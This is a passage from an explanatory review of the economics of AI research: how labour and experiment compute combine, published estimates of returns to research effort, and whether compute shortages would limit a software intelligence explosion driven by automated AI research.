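The parameter ρ (rho), which can take any value up to 1, determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and R is a weighted sum of the two. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, with σ = 1. In the limit as ρ goes to negative infinity, σ is 0 and R equals the smaller of the two inputs, so adding researchers does not raise R when compute is the smaller input.

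The table shows what happens if labour increases and compute stays fixed. L, E and R all start at 1, and a is one-third.

| ρ | σ | R with 10× labour | R with 1,000× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 4.0 | 334 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 126 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| No lower limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort cannot exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 1.5 when σ is 0.5, but it rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.91 it is 58, although a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort to only about 6. A company whose research effort is capped by its compute can therefore still gain a lot from more labour.

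The formula uses the same σ for every mix of inputs. In practice, a team might easily make up for losing a tenth of its chips by designing its experiments more carefully, but not for losing 99 percent of them. A σ estimated from ordinary changes in staffing and budgets might therefore be too high for extreme cases. Researchers disagree about σ even for ordinary changes.

Because both forms combine all inputs into one R, they also assume, as Cunningham and colleagues state, that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments all face the same β. This assumption lets forecasters use the record of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. Those predictions would be wrong if, for example, AI systems used up the easy improvements sooner than people do.

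### Which kind of experiment counts?

In both formulas, E is the total compute available for experiments. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the useful quantity is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

number of experiments = x × experiment compute ÷ compute in a frontier training run.

Here x is the factor by which researchers reduce the compute they need by extrapolating from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't change the number of experiments, because they reduce the compute needed for a test and for a full training run by the same factor.

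The choice greatly affects how fast research effort appears to have grown. Since late 2022, OpenAI's staff has grown at a log rate of about 0.85 a year and its compute at about 1.56. With a labour exponent of one-third, the growth rate of R is

(1/3 × 0.85) + (2/3 × 1.56) = 1.32,

or 3.7× a year. If frontier training runs grew as fast as experiment compute, however, the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow at all. Only the first term remains, and R grew at 0.28, or 1.3× a year. The same growth in software efficiency would then imply an r almost five times as high.

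Neither version seems right for every kind of research, since only some methods need tests near full scale.

### Why spending shares can stand in for elasticities

Nobody can observe the exponent a directly, so economists usually infer it from what companies spend, assuming that a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the amount of research it wants.

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on researchers and $200 million on experiment compute. One percent more labour costs $1 million, and 1 percent more compute costs $2 million. If the extra compute added less than twice as much research as the extra labour, the company could get more research for the same money by moving some spending from compute to labour. If it added more than twice as much, the company should move spending the other way. At the best mix, neither change would help, so the elasticity of R with respect to compute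 must be exactly twice the elasticity with respect to labour.

The general argument uses the price of labour, w, and the price of compute, p. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys:

(∂R/∂L) ÷ w = (∂R/∂E) ÷ p.

Here ∂R/∂L is the extra research effort from one more unit of labour, and ∂R/∂E is the same for compute. It follows that spending on labour, w × L, and spending on compute, p × E, are in the same proportion as L × ∂R/∂L and E × ∂R/∂E. Labour's share of spending is therefore

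s_L = (L × ∂R/∂L) ÷ (L × ∂R/∂L + E × ∂R/∂E).

If doubling both inputs doubles R, the denominator equals R by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. The expression then reduces to L × ∂R/∂L ÷ R, the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the doubling condition doesn't restrict the model, because R has no natural unit and λ can account for any loss from scale.

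Growth in research effort is then an average of the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by spending:

g_R = s_L × g_L + s_E × g_E.

AI research labour adds a third term to the equation, which is inference compute's share of research spending multiplied by the growth of that compute. A company can also calculate the growth of research effort, g_R, by subtracting the average growth in input prices from the growth of its total research budget. Suppose the budget doubles, pay rises 10 percent and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.3. If labour is a third of spending and compute is the rest, average prices fall at a log rate of 0.14, so research effort grows at 0.69 + 0.14 = 0.83, or 2.3×. Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index fits AI research, since compute prices fall quickly and wages don't.

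In the Cobb–Douglas form, a cost-minimizing company spends fixed shares of its budget on researchers and compute, whatever their prices. In the constant-elasticity form, how the shares respond to prices depends on σ. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, the company increases its compute per researcher by a factor of 2^σ. Compute's share of spending rises if σ is above 1, because the increase in compute more than offsets its lower relative price, and falls if σ is below 1. Compute's share has probably risen at AI companies as chips have become cheaper, which suggests a σ above 1. But the share could also have risen because larger models need larger experiments.

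### When the shares mislead

The result fails if a company can't buy as much as it wants at the going price. A company on a waiting list for chips would gain more from another chip than the chip costs, so compute's share of spending understates its importance. Labour's share likewise understates its importance if a company can attract more researchers only by raising everyone's pay. The cost of one more researcher includes the raises for all the others, so the company stops hiring while an extra researcher is still worth more than the salary. Erdil and colleagues add that the next researcher a company hires may be less productive than its average one.

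Companies may also misjudge what their inputs are worth. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still informative, because they show what the company believes those inputs are worth. This defence is reasonable for companies that have divided the same budget many times, but weaker for AI companies, which sign contracts for chips long before they know what experiments they will run.

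Even if a company makes no mistakes, the shares describe only its present mix of inputs. Suppose inference compute for AI researchers grows 100-fold while its share of a constant research budget rises from 0.1 to 10 percent. The estimated increase in the log of research effort is 0.005 if the growth is weighted by the initial share and 0.46 if it is weighted by the final share. Updating the share continuously gives the correct figure of 0.10. Annual data would be too coarse to calculate this if the change happened within months.

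### What the equation leaves out

The right-hand side of the equation does not include training compute, so gains that come from scale alone are counted as gains from research. Suppose efficiency and research effort both grow at 1.10 a year, but 0.30 of the efficiency growth comes from using known methods at larger scale. The ratio of the growth rates is 1, while the true return to research is 0.73. Scale can also make the return to research look too low. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithms that worked well for GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4, so some research only replaces methods that have stopped working. They suggest that the equation could include a term for this depreciation.

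A headcount also leaves out *research taste*, the judgement of which ideas are worth testing. Forecasters could multiply the headcount by a quality factor. Cunningham and colleagues do this for AI researchers, multiplying their number by a power of the model's capability. But good taste also makes experiments more productive. A researcher who can tell in advance that nine of ten ideas will fail needs only a tenth of the compute to find the one that works. Taste then has the same effect as extra compute, so a formula that applies the quality factor only to labour would underestimate the effect of taste, especially if σ is low.

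The equation also omits delays, so effort today raises efficiency today. In reality, a company may need a year or more to get an idea into a released model. If effort grows at a constant rate, the delay doesn't affect the estimate of r. But if the growth rate of effort has just risen from 0.7 to 1.1 a year and efficiency is still growing at 0.7, r appears to be 0.64 even when its true value is 1. Progress can also come in jumps. Stockfish, a public chess program that Erdil and colleagues studied, improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues therefore add random variation to the equation, including occasional large jumps.

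Finally, a constant β means that efficiency can keep growing forever as long as effort does, but real algorithms may have limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, so its efficiency can only double. A limit on one part of training can also limit the overall gain. Suppose a training run has two parts that each take half the compute, and researchers can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute by a factor of ten reduces the total by 45 percent, and even eliminating it would only halve the total. Growth would look rapid at first and then stall, even though the earlier data would not have shown a higher β.

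## How much does software efficiency rise when research effort rises?

The returns to research effort, r, measure how many times efficiency has doubled with each doubling of cumulative research effort. Most central estimates of r for AI and related software lie between 0.8 and 2. Nearly all the intervals around these estimates include 1, the value above which progress would keep accelerating if AI systems did all the research and needed no experiments. The definition of effort also varies between estimates, and this matters as much as the width of the intervals.

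### Counting authors and chess tests

Most later work builds on estimates by Erdil and colleagues. They had only an average rate of efficiency growth for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) and linear programming (a standard method for allocating limited resources). The rate for reinforcement learning is based on how much practice a system needs, not how much compute.

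They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic work. For computer vision, they used papers that OpenAlex labelled with both "computer vision" and "deep learning".

One growth rate can't determine the three unknowns in the idea production function (θ, λ and β), so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They began with a wide range of possible values and then gave more weight to those that made the observed growth likely. Before they used any data, their 90 percent interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed it considerably:

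| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that field has the weakest efficiency data. Another paper stated that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that statement with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to get a two-year doubling time for SAT solver efficiency.

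The intervals also depend partly on the starting assumptions, under which efficiency and effort typically grow exponentially together. A single growth rate is then very informative about r, but much less so about λ and β separately. In computer vision, the interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, with a median of 1.41, though a λ above 1 is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work.

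Stockfish, the open-source chess program, has much better records. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and daily counts of the tests its developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83. The standard error for r was 0.15, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.53 to 1.12. The evidence that more tests led to faster progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

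Chess also shows that the simple ratio can be badly misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year and the number of tests grew 23 percent, so the ratio is 2.4, almost three times the fitted r. With such a low λ and such slow growth in testing, efficiency growth would take nearly eight years to close half of even a small gap from its steady rate, and the record covers only eleven years.

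The chess estimate uses the number of tests as its input, while the others use the number of people, so it is closer to a return on experiments than to a return on labour.

Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models in 2025, using publications on natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate was 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Their new estimate for computer vision was 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09), and their new interval for reinforcement learning was 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, by a small margin.

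Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite these results in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as preliminary evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent AI progress from accelerating once AI does all the research. They note in their supplement that the estimates may be too high for that purpose. Experiment compute was also growing rapidly in those years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from compute.

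### Adjusting the estimate for AI researchers

Forethought has tried to correct the historical estimates for what would change if AI systems took over research while the stock of chips stayed the same. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the question with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

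Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last (r = 0.63). Successive doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (r = 1.71), they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, so progress accelerates.

Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision estimate of about 1.4 and compare it with estimates for other kinds of software. For algorithms in general, they divide a median improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, though they warn against relying on it.

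They raise their estimate of r to account for two kinds of progress that training efficiency misses. Post-training methods such as fine-tuning might increase r by up to a factor of two, and so might new capabilities. They count a capability gain as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Their best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4. Holding hardware constant lowers it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers could not keep increasing the number of experiments they run or look for easy improvements at each new scale.

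Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their r is the response to research labour with compute fixed:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better capabilities | Doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of AI copies | 2.8 |
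| Post-training | Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Fixed experiment compute | Researchers can no longer run more experiments each year | 3 |
| Fixed hardware scale | Researchers run out of easy improvements that only work at larger scales | 1.7 |
| Approaching limits | Returns worsen as software nears the best that is possible | 1.2 |

For the capability adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The adjustment for fixed hardware scale is a factor of 9/16, because efficiency in image classification doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance but every 9 months in Epoch's broader study. The last adjustment assumes that software can improve tenfold about ten more times and that r falls by an equal amount each time until it reaches zero. Three of those tenfold improvements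 would come before 2030.

The upward adjustments multiply the estimate by 2.9 and the downward ones divide it by 3.3, so the net change is small. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median to three times the median. This range is their judgement, not a statistical interval.

The cut for experiment compute, from 4 to 3, looks too small for their model, which gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, labour would account for only half of past progress, and the cut would be from 4 to 2. The remaining steps would then lead to about 0.8. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that the number of such experiments researchers can run has not risen. If so, compute contributed less to past progress than the growth in total compute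 suggests.

The comparison between 9 and 16 months also only weakly supports a cut of almost half, because the two studies used different methods and their results are statistically compatible with each other.

### What one company's inputs imply

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not depend on counting papers. They compared the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute spending after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the growth of software efficiency in language models. The log growth rates were about 1.1 a year for efficiency (3×), 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute spending.

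If labour were the only input, r would be

1.1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.3.

With both inputs, they needed a weight for each. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute's share at 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including pay in company shares and a broader set of research costs, raised it to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill used two-thirds, so research effort grew at

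(1/3 × 0.85) + (2/3 × 1.3) = 1.15

a year, and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.96.

This r measures how much efficiency responds when labour and compute increase together. Labour contributes only a third of it, or 0.32. If a company employs 1 percent more research labour than planned and keeps its compute plans the same, its efficiency will eventually be 0.32 percent higher.

In the Cobb–Douglas form, larger increases in research labour have a modest effect on software efficiency. Permanently doubling labour would eventually make software 25 percent more efficient than on the old path, a lead of about two and a half months if efficiency triples each year. Ten times the labour would roughly double efficiency, for a lead of eight months. A thousand times the labour would raise it ninefold, for a lead of two years.

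The 1.3 and the 0.32 both describe labour, but the 1.3 includes all the gains made while researchers worked, including those from their growing supply of compute. A company that added researchers without adding compute should expect the 0.32.

The lower figure is also the one to compare with 1 to judge whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration with a fixed stock of chips. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, the extra labour raises efficiency by another 25 percent, which adds enough labour to raise it by about 7 percent more, and so on. The gains keep shrinking, and efficiency levels off at about 2.8 times its original level. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to their estimates from publications, dividing by three, which lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42.

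Compute's exact share of spending has little effect on r but a large effect on labour's part of it. At 59 percent, r is 0.99 and labour's part is 0.40. At 75 percent, r is 0.93 and labour's part is 0.23.

The input figures could be too high or too low. Counting compute in operations instead of dollars raises its growth from 1.3 to about 1.56 and lowers r to 0.83. But OpenAI's research staff probably grew more slowly than its total staff. If research labour grew at 0.63 a year instead of 0.85, with compute growth still at 1.3, r would be 1.02.

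### If efficiency grew faster, or scale did part of the work

The growth rate of efficiency matters much more, because the published estimates disagree so widely. Keeping Ho and Whitfill's inputs and changing only this rate gives:

| Efficiency growth per year | Ratio to labour alone | r with both inputs | Labour's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3× | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6× | 2.11 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
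| 10× | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 20× | 3.52 | 2.61 | 0.87 |

If efficiency grows 10× a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all of training, r is about 2, but labour's part of r is still below 1. It would reach 1 only if efficiency grew more than 31× a year. That growth rate is within the widest published intervals but well above every published central estimate.

Gains that came from larger training runs, by contrast, raise the estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale. With the same growth in research effort, r is 0.35 at small scale and 0.80 at the frontier. If a company's training runs stopped growing, its r would probably be lower than 0.80, but not necessarily as low as 0.35, because the company would still work at today's scale.

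The two corrections can cancel out. Suppose efficiency grew 10× a year, but half of that growth on a log scale depended on training runs getting larger. Then r is 1.0 and labour's part is 0.33, almost exactly what Ho and Whitfill found. Tillman calculated a share of roughly half for 2012 to 2023, when the switch to Transformers dominated, so this correction may be too large for recent years.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It relies mainly on inference efficiency, because this determines how many AI researchers can run on a given number of chips. Combining this with three estimates of training efficiency gives a log growth rate of 0.92 a year. Dividing that rate by staff growth of 0.86 gives 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 56 percent of the simulated values exceed 1.

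Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model, so this figure resembles the 1.3 from OpenAI's staff numbers and probably overstates what labour could achieve with fixed compute. If research effort grew at 1.15 a year instead, the return would be 0.80 and labour's part 0.27. Tadepalli also calculated that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the model produces self-sustaining acceleration, while knowing the growth rate of research inputs would remove 11 percent.

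### Why the record fits so many answers

Better measurements would still not show how much of the credit belongs to labour, because OpenAI's staff and compute grew at the same time. Let x be the long-run response of efficiency to labour and y its response to compute. The growth rates then give one equation with two unknowns:

1.1 = 0.85x + 1.3y.

An x of 1.29 and a y of 0 fit perfectly, so compute might not matter at all. An x of 0 and a y of 0.85 also fit perfectly, and in that case extra researchers would achieve nothing. Ho and Whitfill's values of 0.32 for x and 0.64 for y fit no better. They chose these values by assuming that each input's share of spending reflects how productive it is.

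A long data series does not help much if its variables rise together. Erdil and colleagues examined 66 yearly observations of American productivity and research effort. The two variables had a correlation of 0.974, so the data were only about as informative as three uncorrelated observations for estimating λ and β separately. The researchers could not rule out that effort had no effect on productivity. We have no comparable series for language models, only an average rate of efficiency growth over a few years.

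Part of the association may also run from progress to effort, because companies hire more people and buy more chips when a field looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that changed effort but had no other influence on progress, such as an unrelated funding rule. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in computer chess and found none that was convincing. They note that the resulting bias could go in either direction.

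It is also unclear whose effort to count, because OpenAI builds on outside research that has probably grown more slowly than its own. If the relevant research effort doubled each year, rather than growing 3.2-fold as OpenAI's did, r would be 1.6 instead of 0.96. Estimates based on author counts also depend on who is included. A new subfield starts with few researchers and grows quickly, so counting only its authors tends to give a lower r than counting authors across a broader field. But a count of everyone in AI would include many people whose work has nothing to do with language models.

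Finally, efficiency may not have grown at a steady rate. One analysis of benchmark scores suggests that it grew 1.8× a year before April 2024 and 13× a year afterwards. If so, the same growth in effort would give an r of 0.5 in the first period and 2.2 in the second, and neither would be a reliable estimate of the long-run return. The problem is probably less severe than in chess, because research inputs at AI companies have grown about five times as fast as Stockfish's tests. With the same λ, a small gap between the actual growth rate and the steady rate would halve in about 18 months. But ChatGPT came out only four years ago, and reasoning models may have changed the rate again.

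### Experiments that could separate the inputs

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing records and would now learn more from experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves an algorithm. The best researchers often have the biggest budgets now, but random assignment would make budget size independent of skill.

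For example, 20 teams could get 100 chips each and another 20 teams 400 each, and every team could spend six months trying to reduce the compute needed to train the same model. If the teams with 100 chips raised efficiency by 20 percent on a log scale and the teams with 400 raised it by 40 percent, quadrupling compute would have doubled the pace of progress, so the elasticity of pace with respect to compute would be 0.5. A similar trial could vary the number of researchers per team and keep the number of chips constant.

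Such a trial would measure how the pace of research responds at first, but not the eventual effect on efficiency. In the idea production function, the initial response to compute is λ times compute's weight, while the long-run response also depends on β. To estimate β, the experimenters would have to continue the trial until the easy improvements ran out, or start some teams with more efficient software and see how much harder further progress was for them.

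Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how well algorithms discovered in small training runs work in large ones. If small runs reliably predict the results of large ones, a company can make progress with little experiment compute, and labour's part of r could be higher than spending shares imply. A third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since done this for small models and attributed about two-thirds of the gain to data.

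Cost limits all of these experiments. Testing whether an improvement works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Cheaper trials would show how labour and compute combine in small-scale research, but researchers would still have to test whether the relationship changes with scale.

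## Can more researchers make up for a shortage of experiment compute?

More research labour would probably speed up progress even if a company got no more chips, but nobody knows by how much. That depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. The best-known attempt to measure σ at AI companies produced two estimates from the same data, 2.6 and about zero. The first means that labour can easily replace compute, and the second means that it can't replace compute at all.

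### The bottleneck argument

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model will work, so they run experiments, which take compute. A company with a million AI researchers but only its current chips could plan its experiments better. But once it was planning them as well as possible, extra researchers would add nothing. Progress would then slow, because each further improvement takes more experiments to find than the last.

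Tom Davidson quantifies this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), before arguing against it. He uses the constant-elasticity form with equal weights and treats research effort as the pace of software progress. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the pace cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's. One study of US manufacturing found a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, even unlimited labour could not raise the pace above 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, times today's.

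| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labour | With 1,000× | With 100,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

Estimates from the wider economy put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which gives ceilings between roughly 2 and 100.

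The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With equal weights, it is 5.7 when ρ is −0.4 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. If compute's weight is instead two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate of spending shares implies, the ceiling falls to 2.8 and 7.6 respectively. So if spending shares are a good guide to the weights, assuming equal weights overstates how much adding researchers can help.

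### Why factories may be a poor guide

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which is higher than most estimates for other industries. The estimates for other industries usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Applying them to a thousandfold increase in labour means extrapolating the formula far beyond its tested range.

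Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that when many workers arrive suddenly, they have too little equipment at first, but companies later invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Factories can take years to adapt in this way, but Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work within days or weeks.

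The economic data also show what happens when there are more workers, but not when workers are smarter or faster. A survey that Davidson cites asked eight AI researchers to imagine that every researcher at a company was as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. If they are right, the manufacturing value of ρ must be too low, because better staff alone would exceed the 5.7-fold limit it implies. But the sample is small, and none of the eight has seen such a company.

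Davidson also finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, because abundant labour could improve every part of AI training and could design much better experiments. A washing-machine factory has far less room for such gains. This argument is weaker than the others, since it relies on an intuition about the quantity in dispute.

He concludes that a shortage of compute would probably not stop an acceleration in its early stages, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that the results diverge sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

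### Is today's mix of inputs balanced?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that such calculations assume labour and compute are in balance today. In his example, a company has all of today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. Bob could set his own labour and compute to 1, apply the same formula and conclude that unlimited labour would speed up progress only a few times. He would be wrong, because real companies with the same chips are already far more than a few times as fast as he is. His mistake is to treat a severe shortage of labour as a balanced starting point, and the calculations for today's companies might contain a milder version of it.

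Davidson replied that today's companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and that those researchers ask for more chips, so both inputs must still be valuable. At Bob's company, by contrast, nobody would pay for more chips, because Bob can't use the ones he has. The reply shows that neither input is useless today, but not that they deserve equal weight.

Greenblatt also pointed to the field's history. He estimated that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, while labour at the frontier has grown by three or four, so compute per researcher has risen at least 10,000-fold. If the inputs are balanced today and ρ is −0.4, a 1 percent increase in labour in 2012 would have raised research effort by only about 0.02 percent, and companies should have spent almost their whole research budget on compute. Under the same assumptions, compute's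 share of spending should have fallen as chips became cheaper, but it has probably risen.

Davidson accepted this argument against the simple formula and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments has changed much less than the supply of compute.

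### Estimating σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, so the growth in compute per employee should show how readily companies replace one input with the other.

For a company that chooses the cheapest mix,

ln(E ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + constant,

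where E is experiment compute, L is labour, w is pay and p is the price of an operation. The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu fitted it to 27 yearly observations, with a separate constant for each company so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the slope. They assumed that AI did no research work before 2025.

The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. When pay rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. If σ is this high, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute without limit.

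Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to E ÷ T, where T is the compute in the company's frontier training runs. One such experiment becomes more expensive as T grows, and this adds a term to the equation:

ln(E ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant.

This time σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty in the data is included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a company with plenty of researchers gains nothing by adding more unless it can also run more near-frontier experiments.

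The two results have opposite implications for research by AI systems on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating as long as λ is greater than β, meaning that returns to research effort are above 1. If σ is exactly 1, progress keeps accelerating only if λ times labour's weight is greater than β. If σ is below 1, it keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

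### Why one definition reverses the answer

Suppose that over several years the price of compute falls tenfold relative to pay. A company responds by using 100 times as much experiment compute per researcher, and its largest training runs also grow 100-fold. These invented figures give two very different values of σ:

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per researcher | Rises 100× | Stays the same |
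| Price relative to pay | Falls 10× | Rises 10× |
| Implied σ | ln 100 ÷ ln 10 = 2 | ln 1 ÷ ln 10 = 0 |

In the first column, compute has become cheap and the company buys much more of it, so compute looks like a good substitute for labour. In the second, the company runs as many experiments per researcher as before even though each one costs ten times as much, so experiments look indispensable. The company did the same thing in both cases, so we can't tell from its purchases alone whether it bought more compute because the price fell or because larger models needed larger experiments.

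Whitfill and Wu see an advantage in each version. The data on raw compute are better. But if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed greatly. This is evidence against the version that uses raw compute, but it doesn't establish the version that includes training-run size, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both equations are wrong.

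### Problems with the data

The data on experiment compute are the weakest, because Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of a company's training compute. If companies expanded their experiments relative to their training runs as compute became cheaper, the first estimate of σ is too low.

The assumption weakens the second estimate more than the first. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so Whitfill and Wu have assumed, rather than measured, how one of their two inputs changed over time. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data.

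The figures for staff and pay are rough too. To estimate the price of compute, Whitfill and Wu used cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each company had each year. When a company released no major model in a year, they reused the previous year's training compute. The 27 observations also come from four companies whose staff and compute mostly grew together, so they provide less information than 27 independent observations would.

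Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The version with local wages addresses the bias that can arise when researchers become more productive, since their pay and their use of compute may both rise without either causing the other. Local wages for skilled workers affect what an AI company must pay but should have little direct effect on how it does research. Using them barely changed the results.

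In the last row, σ falls to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar. With a standard error of 0.10, this estimate is indistinguishable from 1, the boundary between the two. For this row, they let the price of compute fall faster because better software gets more out of each operation, but they didn't adjust the quantity. If each operation has become more useful, the effective amount of compute per researcher has also grown faster. In the invented example above, a tenfold gain in software efficiency would lower σ from 2 to 1 if it affected only the price, but to 1.5 if it affected both price and quantity.

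Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They say it is still unclear whether researchers need more experiment compute as training runs grow.

### Ways around a shortage

A company short of compute could choose its experiments better. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about what would happen if AI did all the research. One thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better researchers could concentrate on those. AI systems doing research could also read the entire literature, watch every run and stop failing ones early. Another researcher said many people are already very good at choosing experiments, and random noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get.

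Better selection of experiments also has an arithmetic limit. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect selection would produce ten times as many improvements from the same compute. Any further gain would have to come from better ideas or from experiments that use less compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes too far in arguing that a company should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best human researchers. An AI with mediocre ideas can still write code and fix bugs. But many mediocre ideas would be of little use to a company that can't test the good ones it already has.

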